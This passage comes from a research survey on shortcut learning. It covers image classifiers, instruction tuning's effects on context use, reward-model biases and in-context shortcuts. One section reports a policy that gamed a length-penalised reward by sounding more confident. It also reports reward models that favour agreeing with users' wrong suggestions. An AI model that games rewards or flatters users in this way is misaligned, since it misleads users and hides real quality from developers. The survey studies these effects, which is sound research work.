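2. Discard its last layer and run a small, group-balanced set of held-out images through the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer to the resulting features with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, using a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the network's last layer on ten random balanced subsets of held-out images and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Refitting the layer on the original training images worked less well, probably because the network had already memorised the exceptions among them.

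This suggests that the network had learned the core feature but given it too little weight. Waterbirds alone is weak evidence for that, because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognize birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the spurious feature, and the bottom picture was harder to classify.

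Kirichenko and colleagues used the same kind of images as Shah and colleagues, whose networks had seemed to ignore complex features altogether. When the top picture always matched the label in training, Kirichenko and colleagues' networks scored 0% in the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the bottom picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When 1% or 5% of the training examples broke the correlation, networks with a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three tasks. At least some of the complex features were therefore probably present inside the networks.

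However, the paper's title overstates how well retraining the last layer reduces reliance on texture. Retraining that layer on ImageNet images repainted in random styles raised the share of shape answers on the cat-and-elephant test from 21.4% to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the repainted images raised the share of shape answers to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

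### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation doesn't need to know the spurious feature. It needs to know which environment each example came from, such as a hospital or a camera location. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed it on the idea that a core feature should predict the label in the same way everywhere. The objective has two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that turns the features into an answer:

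min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls a classifier that meets the condition an invariant predictor.

Suppose the bird, as the network reads it, indicates the correct label 90% of the time in each of two regions, while the background does so 95% of the time in the first and 85% in the second. With squared error, the best weight for a cue used alone is 2p − 1, where p is how often it is right. For the bird, that is 0.8 in both regions, which meets the condition. For the background, it is 0.9 in the first region and 0.7 in the second, which doesn't.

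A second spurious feature can make this fail. Suppose a photographer's signature is right 85% of the time in the first region and 95% in the second, and the three cues err independently. The background and the signature compensate for each other, so their sum predicts the label equally well in both regions. The best classifier using the bird and this sum gives the bird a weight of 0.35 and each spurious feature 0.36, in both regions. It meets the condition and has a lower loss than the bird alone, so the method selects it. At a new location where both spurious features are wrong, their combined weight exceeds the bird's and the classifier predicts the wrong label.

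Data from a third region could expose the combination, but more spurious features would require more regions, and in practice nobody knows how many such features there are. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) examines the method's failures. A cue that is equally reliable in every training environment also escapes detection, however many environments there are. For example, if every hospital treats collapsed lungs with chest tubes, the tube is an invariant predictor of a collapsed lung.

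The optimisation is also difficult, because checking the condition means solving a second training problem inside the first. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this as generally infeasible and notes that the original paper's main guarantee covers only linear models, and only when the training environments are diverse enough.

### Upweighting the errors of a first model

Some methods are meant to find the exceptions to a shortcut without labels that mark them. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first model in the standard way, with regularisation, and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model in which those examples count for more. If the first model has learned the shortcut, its errors should include most of the exceptions.

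The early-stopped Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained suggests what such a list contains. It got 7.1% of the worst training group right, so the list would include about 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But the network got about 660 of the 4,795 training images wrong in total, and only 240 images show a bird on a mismatched background. Most of the upweighted images would therefore be birds on their usual background that the network hadn't yet learned to recognise. The mix of images on the list depends heavily on when the first model stops training.

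Liu and colleagues still use group labels on a small validation set (examples held out for tuning) to choose such settings. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this field, including those that train without group labels, use them for tuning. They argue that anyone who has the labels should also train on them, as last-layer retraining does.

A more recent method, by Fazla and Hashemi, selects training data. They first train a deliberately biased network by giving more weight after each pass to the examples with the lowest loss. They then train a second network, adding its score to the logarithm of the first network's probability so that it gains little from repeating what the first already predicts. The first network gives each example a difficulty score for its spurious feature, and the second gives it one for its core feature. They use these difficulty scores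 to choose a subset of the data and train an ordinary network on it.

With 10% of the Waterbirds training data, they report an improvement of 11.33 points in worst-group accuracy over standard training, and say that the method beats others that need group labels. But an 11-point gain would beat the 92.9% from last-layer retraining only if standard training already reached about 82%, well above the figures that Sagawa and colleagues or Kirichenko and colleagues obtained for it.

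### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that raising it can reduce reliance on shortcuts without group labels. They trained ResNet-18 on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in all but 2.5% of the images, and tested it on digits whose colour no longer predicted the label. Its accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate. On a version of the stars and moons with 10% exceptions, a simple network's accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 81.2%.

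Their explanation is that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, so it gets the exceptions wrong with high confidence. Under cross-entropy loss, confident errors have the most influence on the weights. If 5% of examples are exceptions with a margin of −1 and the rest have a margin of +1, the exceptions supply 13% of the total influence on the outputs. Making all the outputs five times larger raises that share to 89%, so the large learning rate in effect reweights the data toward the exceptions.

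Test accuracy was higher at learning rates where the exceptions' share of the loss reached a higher peak during training. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate changes many other things as well. The survey by Ye and colleagues associates large learning rates with simple patterns shared across examples, and small ones with complex patterns and memorisation. That would suggest more shortcuts at large rates.

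Barsbey and colleagues also compared the learning rate with other training settings. The table gives the best accuracy ResNet-18 reached when they tuned each setting, on three tasks where the correlation did not hold in the test images.

| What they tuned | Coloured digits | Digit beside an object | Bright and dim digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
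| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| That penalty, with a high learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

(Momentum carries part of each update into the next, and batch size is the number of examples per update.) The learning rate has no clear lead in accuracy. Its advantage in the experiments is that it also produces networks that stay accurate when researchers remove many units.

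The effect was smaller on photographs. Worst-group accuracy for a transformer trained on the celebrity collection ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, far below the 88.9% that group DRO reached in the earlier study. These results may not be comparable, because Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one, the reverse of the usual task.

### Results on Waterbirds

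| Method | Use of group labels | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, Sagawa and colleagues | Tuning | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups, same study | Training and tuning | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO, same study | Training and tuning | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Standard training, Kirichenko and colleagues | None | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Last-layer retraining, same study | Last layer and tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
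| *Just Train Twice*, as listed in that study | Tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% |

All the networks are ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet weights, and the averages are weighted by the group proportions in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged their own results over five runs. They also trained their new last layer on validation images that the other methods used only for tuning, so their method's 1.5-point lead over group DRO is weak evidence that it is the better method. The paper on invariant risk minimisation came out before Waterbirds existed, so it has no results on that dataset. Barsbey and colleagues report that higher learning rates also helped on Waterbirds, but they show this only in a graph.

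Every remedy in the table lowers average accuracy by two to five points. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the background predicts the bird in data with these proportions.

The two results for standard training differ by 11 points in the worst group, about as much as the improvement Fazla and Hashemi report. A new method can therefore seem better than it is when the baseline is badly tuned. Barsbey and colleagues give a similar warning about the learning rate, which changed accuracy by around 50 points on some of their tasks.

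### Tuned baselines

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how much of the reported progress remained in a fair comparison. Both researchers had also worked on invariant risk minimisation. They ran nine algorithms under the same procedure on seven datasets, each with data from several domains. Carefully implemented standard training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

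They also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained versions. Choosing is difficult because a version that relies on a shortcut can score best on familiar data, and a real user wouldn't have scores from the new domain. They therefore compared three selection rules.

The gains on Waterbirds still appear to be real. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned standard training by its worst-group accuracy, over the same range of penalties and training lengths as the other methods, and it still trailed group DRO by almost 28 points. But group DRO used labels showing which training examples break a known correlation, and algorithms tested on new domains usually lack that information. Together, the two studies suggest that these labels account for more of the improvement than the choice of algorithm does.

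### Disagreement between benchmarks

A method may also do well because of the benchmark used to test it. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 methods and found that their ranking depends on the benchmark. The ranking on Waterbirds is only mildly correlated with the ranking on the celebrity photographs, and negatively correlated with that on NICO++, another image benchmark. Last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds and second-to-last on NICO++.

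Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **Failure of standard training:** a network trained in the standard way should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem, and disagree with those that don't.

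For the third criterion, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one network in the standard way and another with each group weighted by the inverse of its size. To calculate the measure, K, they divided the probability that the reweighted network assigned to the correct labels in the worst group by the probability that the standard network assigned to them, then took the logarithm. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot.

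| Benchmark | K | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs for studying backgrounds, failed all three criteria. MultiNLI failed the third, so group DRO's large gain on it may not come from preventing shortcuts. For NICO++, K was −0.47, so the reweighted network did worse than the standard one. These results probably explain much of the disagreement with Waterbirds, because a method for preventing shortcuts helps little when something else makes the task hard.

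Group DRO and three simpler methods based on resampling or reweighting performed well most consistently. In Bell and colleagues' runs, a method that blends pairs of training images had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, at 86.98%. The original papers on group DRO and last-layer retraining both report higher figures for those methods.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K and using whichever method won on the benchmark with the closest value. On six of eight test datasets, the method chosen this way did better than the one with the best overall average. The mean improvement was only about a third of a point, though, and on one dataset the chosen method did 3.6 points worse. Choosing the right benchmark seems to matter more for deciding whether there is a shortcut to fix than for picking a method.

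### Why open-ended text is harder

Computing K requires group labels. Bell and colleagues also tested all three criteria in a form that requires them, and left benchmarks without such labels to future research. This is a serious restriction for language models, where the possible spurious features are many and mostly unknown. Ten yes-or-no features and two classes define 2,048 groups, so a dataset the size of Waterbirds would average about two examples per group.

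CivilComments is a text-classification dataset of online comments, which a model must label as toxic or not. Its benchmark version marks whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, and combining these with the toxicity label gives 16 overlapping groups. Worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, therefore covers only the marked identities. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 55.6%, while group DRO, last-layer retraining and *Just Train Twice* all scored between 69% and 70.1%.

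A chat model's answers don't fall into a fixed set of labels, so there are no groups to balance. A first model's errors are also hard to list when many different replies would be acceptable. The last layer of a language model predicts the next token, so before retraining it on balanced data, someone would have to decide what balance means for every kind of request.

Remedies for instruction-tuned models also need a different approach, because a language model's task changes with each request. A network should learn not to rely on the word "never" as a cue in MultiNLI, but a model that gives the word less weight will respond incorrectly to the instruction "never mention the price".

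## How instruction tuning changes the use of context

Instruction tuning trains a language model to do what its users ask, which often requires using text they supply, such as an itinerary or a table of scores. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that context reliance rises at first during tuning, as one would expect, but falls later in the same training run. Context reliance is how often the model answers from the supplied text when that text contradicts its parametric knowledge.

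### The rise and fall of context reliance

Goyal and colleagues tuned three open models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B (the numbers give the billions of weights), on public instruction collections called TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 training steps, they ran standard benchmarks for maths, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They also ran tests in which the prompt contradicts something the model knows:

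- **World facts:** 400 questions about invented passages. In one passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the government moves to Herat. The question asks for the capital of Afghanistan.
- **Biographies:** life stories of real people with the names swapped, so that Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa.
- **Famous quotations:** requests such as "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to write "heavy" although the familiar ending is "fonder".

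When Llama2-7B was trained on TULU, the share of world-fact questions it answered from the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually declined. The share of quotations it completed with the requested ending rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Overall, context reliance rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%, while the average benchmark score kept rising. Context reliance also rose and then fell with the other models and instruction datasets.

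A developer who watched only the benchmarks would have seen no reason to stop instruction tuning. Even SQuAD, the reading-comprehension benchmark, might not reveal the decline in the model's use of context. Its passages generally agree with what the model already knows, so a model can score well by answering from memory.

The decline also appeared when Goyal and colleagues told the model to answer only from the supplied context. Most of their runs trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, but the result was the same when they updated all the weights.

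### Ruling out simpler explanations

The model might have learned facts during tuning that conflicted with the test passages. To check this, Goyal and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that named a country or a capital, about 5% of the dataset. They then tested the model on passages with false capitals, such as an invented history in which France's capital is Lyon. Context reliance still rose and then fell, so the model had come to rely on memory over context even for facts that the tuning data didn't mention.

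Overfitting doesn't explain the result either, because performance on the quotations peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, when the model hadn't yet seen any example twice. General forgetting is also unlikely, since the benchmark scores were improving.

The decline might also have happened because too few training examples included context. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a separate context, so Goyal and colleagues tuned a model on those alone. Context reliance still rose at first and then fell. The same happened when they tuned on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

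The researchers then measured how well the model could predict each training response with the context removed, and discarded the 25% that it predicted best. With this filter, context reliance barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall at all on SQuAD. The filtered Alpaca data also gave lower benchmark scores, but neither those scores nor the smaller dataset can explain the improvement, because the context-only version of Alpaca was also smaller and gave lower scores, and context reliance still fell. This suggests that the decline comes from examples that include context but don't require it.

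### Emmy and Einstein

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with two training examples. In one, the context is a statement that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played. The model has no other information about Emmy, so it has to use the context. The other example is the same except that it is about Einstein, so the model can also answer from memory.

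Their explanation is a form of the gradient competition seen in image classifiers:

1. At first, the model predicts the answer about Einstein well and the answer about Emmy badly. Examples like Emmy's have the larger errors, so they dominate the gradient and push the model towards using the context.
2. As the model gets better at using the context, the errors on these examples shrink, and so does their influence.
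3. More of the remaining gradient then comes from examples like Einstein's. Memory is the stronger clue for these, so the model reduces its error by relying on memory more.
4. When a test passage contradicts memory, this shift makes the model more likely to give the remembered answer.

They analyse the process in a transformer with one layer. Attention is the weight that a transformer gives to each piece of the text when it computes the next token. Leaving out a term that plays little part, the score of an answer is

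a·C + (1 − a)·S

where a is the share of attention on the context, C is how strongly the context supports the answer, and S is how strongly the person's name supports it through memory. Each training example pushes a up or down in proportion to the model's error multiplied by C − S.

Suppose C is 2 for both correct answers, while S is 0 for Emmy and 6 for Einstein. The one wrong answer has a score of 0, and the error is the probability the model gives it.

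| Attention on context | Error, Emmy | Push towards context | Error, Einstein | Push towards name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

With equal numbers of both examples, the overall push is towards the context when attention is at 50% and towards the name when it is at 90%. However, if training took small steps from 50%, attention in this example would rise to about 87%, where the pushes balance, and stay there rather than fall again.

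The proof by Goyal and colleagues has a similar limit. It shows that, for some learning rate, the first training step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back, which requires a first step large enough to overshoot. The proof therefore explains why the two kinds of example move attention in opposite directions, but not why a real model relies less and less on context over hundreds of steps.

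Goyal and colleagues also prove that tuning can teach the model the facts about Emmy, so that her example no longer requires the context. This could prolong the decline over repeated passes through the data, but it can't easily explain why the decline starts during the first pass, when most examples are new. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context did rise and then fall during tuning, as the theory predicts. They don't draw a causal conclusion from this, because information from the context spreads to other tokens as it passes through a deep network.

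### Text marked as the user's

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding information in its context, even when that information doesn't contradict what the model learned in training. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. They tested eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, before and after their developers' instruction tuning, and most of the models missed more of the sentence after tuning.

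Much of this loss depended on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the hidden sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned model could therefore still retrieve the information, but less reliably when the markers identified the text as the user's.

Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn during tuning to give such text less attention. In each model, they examined one attention head, a unit that computes its own set of attention weights. Adding the template reduced this head's attention to the user's text in every model. But they had chosen the head that attended most to that text without the template, which makes some reduction likely. The reduction also appeared in models that still found every hidden sentence, so it doesn't always cause a failure.

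Wang and colleagues got better evidence by changing the attention weights directly. Increasing attention to the user's text raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's score from 92.1% to 93.8%, closing a little under half of the gap to its score without the template. They chose how much to increase attention using the same test, which could have inflated the result. The change also reduced accuracy from 46.2% to 45.8% on questions that require arithmetic with numbers from a passage. They acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the problem.

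### Filtering, counterfactual data and an indicator token

Both groups blame training examples that a model can answer without the context. Goyal and colleagues' filter removes many of these examples, but it lowers benchmark scores and only works if the dataset stores the context separately from the request, which many instruction datasets don't do.

Developers can instead add counterfactual examples, in which the context contradicts memory and the training answer follows the context. The context might name Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, for example. Relying on memory then increases the training error. When Goyal and colleagues added such data equal to 10% of Alpaca, the model followed the altered biographies much more often but did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Adding 1% counterfactual data to TULU left SQuAD accuracy about the same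 but did little to stop the decline in context reliance.

Tuning a model to rely on context suits systems meant to answer from a particular set of documents, and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses counterfactual data for this purpose. Such tuning is riskier for a general assistant. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made its answers more faithful to the context but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The replies also became shorter, but scores fell considerably even among replies of similar length.

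Goyal and colleagues also tried updating only the weights that control attention, so that the model would store fewer new facts. This helped with the world facts but not with the biographies or quotations.

Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps all the training examples and labels those that need the context. They run each example through a small model they have already tuned and measure how much of its attention goes to the user's text while it produces the response. If this attention score exceeds 0.6, they add a special token to the request. They labelled 10% of the requests in the ShareGPT collection, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. After training, users can add the same token when they want an answer to depend on the text they supply.

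The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. The chat rating comes from GPT-4, which judged replies to general requests.

| Training data | Hidden sentence: ordinary tuning | With token | SQuAD: ordinary tuning | With token | Chat rating: ordinary tuning | With token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% | 70.1% | 76.8% | 79.1% | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% | 97.3% | 83.8% | 85.8% | 5.71 | 5.81 |
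| WizardLM | 73.8% | 92.5% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 5.78 | 6.23 |

SQuAD scores rose for all three models trained on all three collections, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The large gains in retrieval came where ordinary tuning had worked badly. The chat rating for ShareGPT fell noticeably, possibly because few of its examples carried the token.

In these comparisons, Wang and colleagues added the token to every test request for the models they had trained with it. Testing the same models without the token would have shown how much of the gain depends on it. Wang and colleagues warn that the token could trigger other habits that the labelled examples share, such as a style of writing.

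### When the context is wrong

Following the context isn't always right. If a web page says that Lionel Messi plays basketball, a model that repeats the claim does worse than one that ignores it. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument after comparing three newer small models with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers presented each false claim either in one sentence or in a short passage with supporting detail, such as an invented NBA career for Messi. The table shows how often the models followed the false claims.

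| Model | One sentence: before tuning | After | Detailed passage: before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues consider the lower figures for single sentences an improvement, since the tuned models reject an unsupported falsehood. But the tuned models accept the claim almost every time in the detailed passage, where it is just as false. So they seem to respond more to how the claim is presented than to whether it is true. The detailed passages also repeat the claim, which could add to their effect.

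Their results strengthen the link between attention and the choice of source. Largely the same attention heads influenced this choice before and after tuning. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the context lowered the untuned Gemma model's context reliance by 83 percentage points, while disabling five random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues compared only the untuned and finished models, so they couldn't see whether context reliance had risen before it fell.

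The objection applies to only some of Goyal and colleagues' tests. Answering "Kabul" may be a sensible response to a doubtful passage, at least if nobody has told the model to use the passage. In the quotation test, the user asks for a sentence ending in "heavy" and makes no false claim, so "fonder" is wrong. Performance also declined when the model was instructed to answer only from the context, which makes the intended source clear.

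A fairer test specifies which source the model should use. Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran such a test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, using 100 factual questions and five larger models. Each question came with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The instructions told the model to answer either from the supplied text only or from its own knowledge.

| Model | Used the false sentence when told to use the document | Used it when told to use its own knowledge |
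|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

All five models could follow the document. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini could usually ignore it as well, while Llama and DeepSeek often failed to.

Jeripity Venkata also tested 450 questions without saying which source to use. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.4% of the time and Claude 99.1%, so these models don't generally ignore context. This may be partly because many of the questions were obscure. Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of them correctly, and a model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for rejecting a document about it. But GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence for 98.7% of the most popular subjects.

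When GPT-5.5 had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it switched to the false answer in the context 84.0% of the time overall and 71.0% for the most popular subjects. Context reliance therefore depends on both the conversation and the model, so a single percentage can't describe it.

The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude don't show whether context reliance rose and fell during their training. Testing that requires copies of each model from different stages of tuning, which the developers don't release. Answering a short question with one false sentence is also easier than finding an answer in a long passage, so good results on such questions don't rule out the failures that Wang and colleagues found.

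### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Instruction tuning can also teach a model to associate a type of task with the grammar of the request. For their experiment on OLMo-2, Shaib and colleagues built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts about 10,225 subjects. The facts covered 17 types of relation, such as a place's country or a film's genre, across four areas: locations, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of relation had its own sequence of parts of speech.

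They kept the wording vague so that the words would not reveal the type of fact. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. After training, they tested five versions of each prompt:

- **Exact:** the wording used in training.
- **Synonym:** the same sentence pattern with words of similar meaning.
- **Antonym:** the same pattern with words of opposite meaning.
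- **Disfluent:** the same pattern filled with random words.
- **Paraphrase:** a similar meaning in a different sentence pattern.

They used each version with the type of fact it belonged to and with facts from another subject area. These are the results for the model with 7 billion weights:

| Version | Usual subject area | Another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 92% | 51% |
| Synonym | 91% | 43% |
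| Antonym | 90% | 49% |
| Disfluent | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase | 75% | 63% |

Like the largest model, this one usually failed on disfluent prompts such as the nonsense question about Paris.

The fall from 92% to 51% is hard to interpret because the prompt's wording is vague. Paris has an "established relationship" with France, but also with the Seine and the Eiffel Tower. In training, the sentence pattern was often the best clue to the intended relation, so changing the pattern made the question ambiguous as well as unfamiliar. The pattern may matter less for an ordinary question such as "Where is Paris located?", because the wording specifies the relation.

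The paraphrase scores suggest that the model had learned more than the pattern. It still completed 75% of the facts in the usual subject area when the sentence structure changed, and this figure rose from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest. But even the largest model scored only 50% on paraphrases from another subject area.

Shaib and colleagues also tested the released OLMo-2-7B on tasks known to be in its instruction data. When prompts were reworded with synonyms, the model classified sentiment with 85% accuracy for familiar sentence patterns and 48% for unfamiliar ones. On a natural language inference task, the figures were 61% and 46%. These tests use more natural requests, but the way the researchers sorted the patterns inflates the gaps, as it did for GPT-4o. Sentence patterns can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

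As a remedy, they suggest varying the sentence patterns within each subject area of the training data. This would weaken the correlation without removing any subject, but they did not test it.

### Reward models that favour length or format

After instruction tuning, developers often train a language model further with a reward model, a network that scores replies. The reward model learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If the better replies tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the language model then learns to write longer replies.

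Other surface features can have the same effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting were associated with people's choices in parts of RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, so the cues are present in the preference data. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than guessing on difficult comparisons that control for style.

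In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length could outweigh correctness. For each school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a wordier correct one of about 477 words. A reward model should prefer the shorter correct answer to the wrong one as often as it prefers the longer correct answer to the wrong one.

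The oldest of the five reward models performed close to chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was longer. Several newer models, by contrast, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to keep the models from favoring long answers, and this seems to have made them prefer short ones.

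The reward models also penalised uncertainty and favoured agreement with the user. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. On questions they otherwise got right, they preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these preferences without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for the preference for agreeing with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

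Another remedy is counterfactual data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) starts with pairs in which neither reply has a particular trait, such as vagueness or heavy jargon, and rewrites the rejected reply to add it. Training on these pairs penalizes a reward model for favoring the trait.

Suppressing one cue can shift training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using a reward model's score minus a penalty for long replies. The replies became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

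Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model could no longer earn reward by writing more, so it earned it by sounding confident. Part of the effect may also be that a short reply has less room for doubts or reasoning. Either way, someone who checked only the length of the replies would have thought the penalty worked.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies can also miss the problem. During training, the language model produces new replies that exploit the reward model's remaining biases, and the fixed set may contain few replies like them. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several traits, as well as correctness, in the replies a model produces after optimisation. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

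## When an instruction conflicts with the pattern of the conversation

A language model can pick up a shortcut from its prompt after training has ended. Users often show a model a few solved examples before giving it a new case, and the model works out the task from them without any change to its weights, a process called in-context learning. If an irrelevant detail accompanies one of the answers in the examples, the model can follow that detail instead of doing the task.

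### Shortcuts from examples in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted such details in prompts for judging the sentiment of reviews. Each prompt contained four labelled reviews, and every review with one of the labels ended in a meaningless addition, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut." If that label was "positive", the researchers then added the same sentence to negative reviews that the model had to judge. A model that followed the added sentence instead of the review would answer "positive".

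The table averages their results over three sets of reviews for OPT, a family of models from 2022.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary reviews | Points lost, added word | Points lost, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8% | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3% | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0% | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 93.3% | 20.2 | 33.2 |

When the additions appeared only in the examples, accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points, so their presence alone can't explain losses of 30 points.

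Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models use these shortcuts more. That holds for the largest model with the added word, but the added sentence hurt all four models about equally. When the task was to find a film director's name, the largest model lost less than the smallest. With eight examples, a cue that appeared in only one did more damage than a cue that appeared in four, which is odd if the models were estimating a correlation. A model that looks for the most similar example and copies its label might behave this way.

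A survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, calls such shortcuts "acquired" and distinguishes them from "instinctive" ones, which a model has regardless of the prompt. A habit of choosing the last option in a list would be instinctive. One acquired shortcut is a tendency to repeat the most frequent answer in the examples, even when another answer is correct.

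One possible remedy is to train a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that this makes the model follow cues less but doesn't teach it which ones to follow. The paper also reports that models sometimes answered all the example questions again before the new one, so a scoring program that read only the first line graded the answer to the wrong question.

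### Fifty replies that ignore the instruction

A model given only examples has to guess what the user wants. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) removed most of this guesswork by giving models an explicit instruction. They then added up to 50 pre-written replies that broke the instruction.

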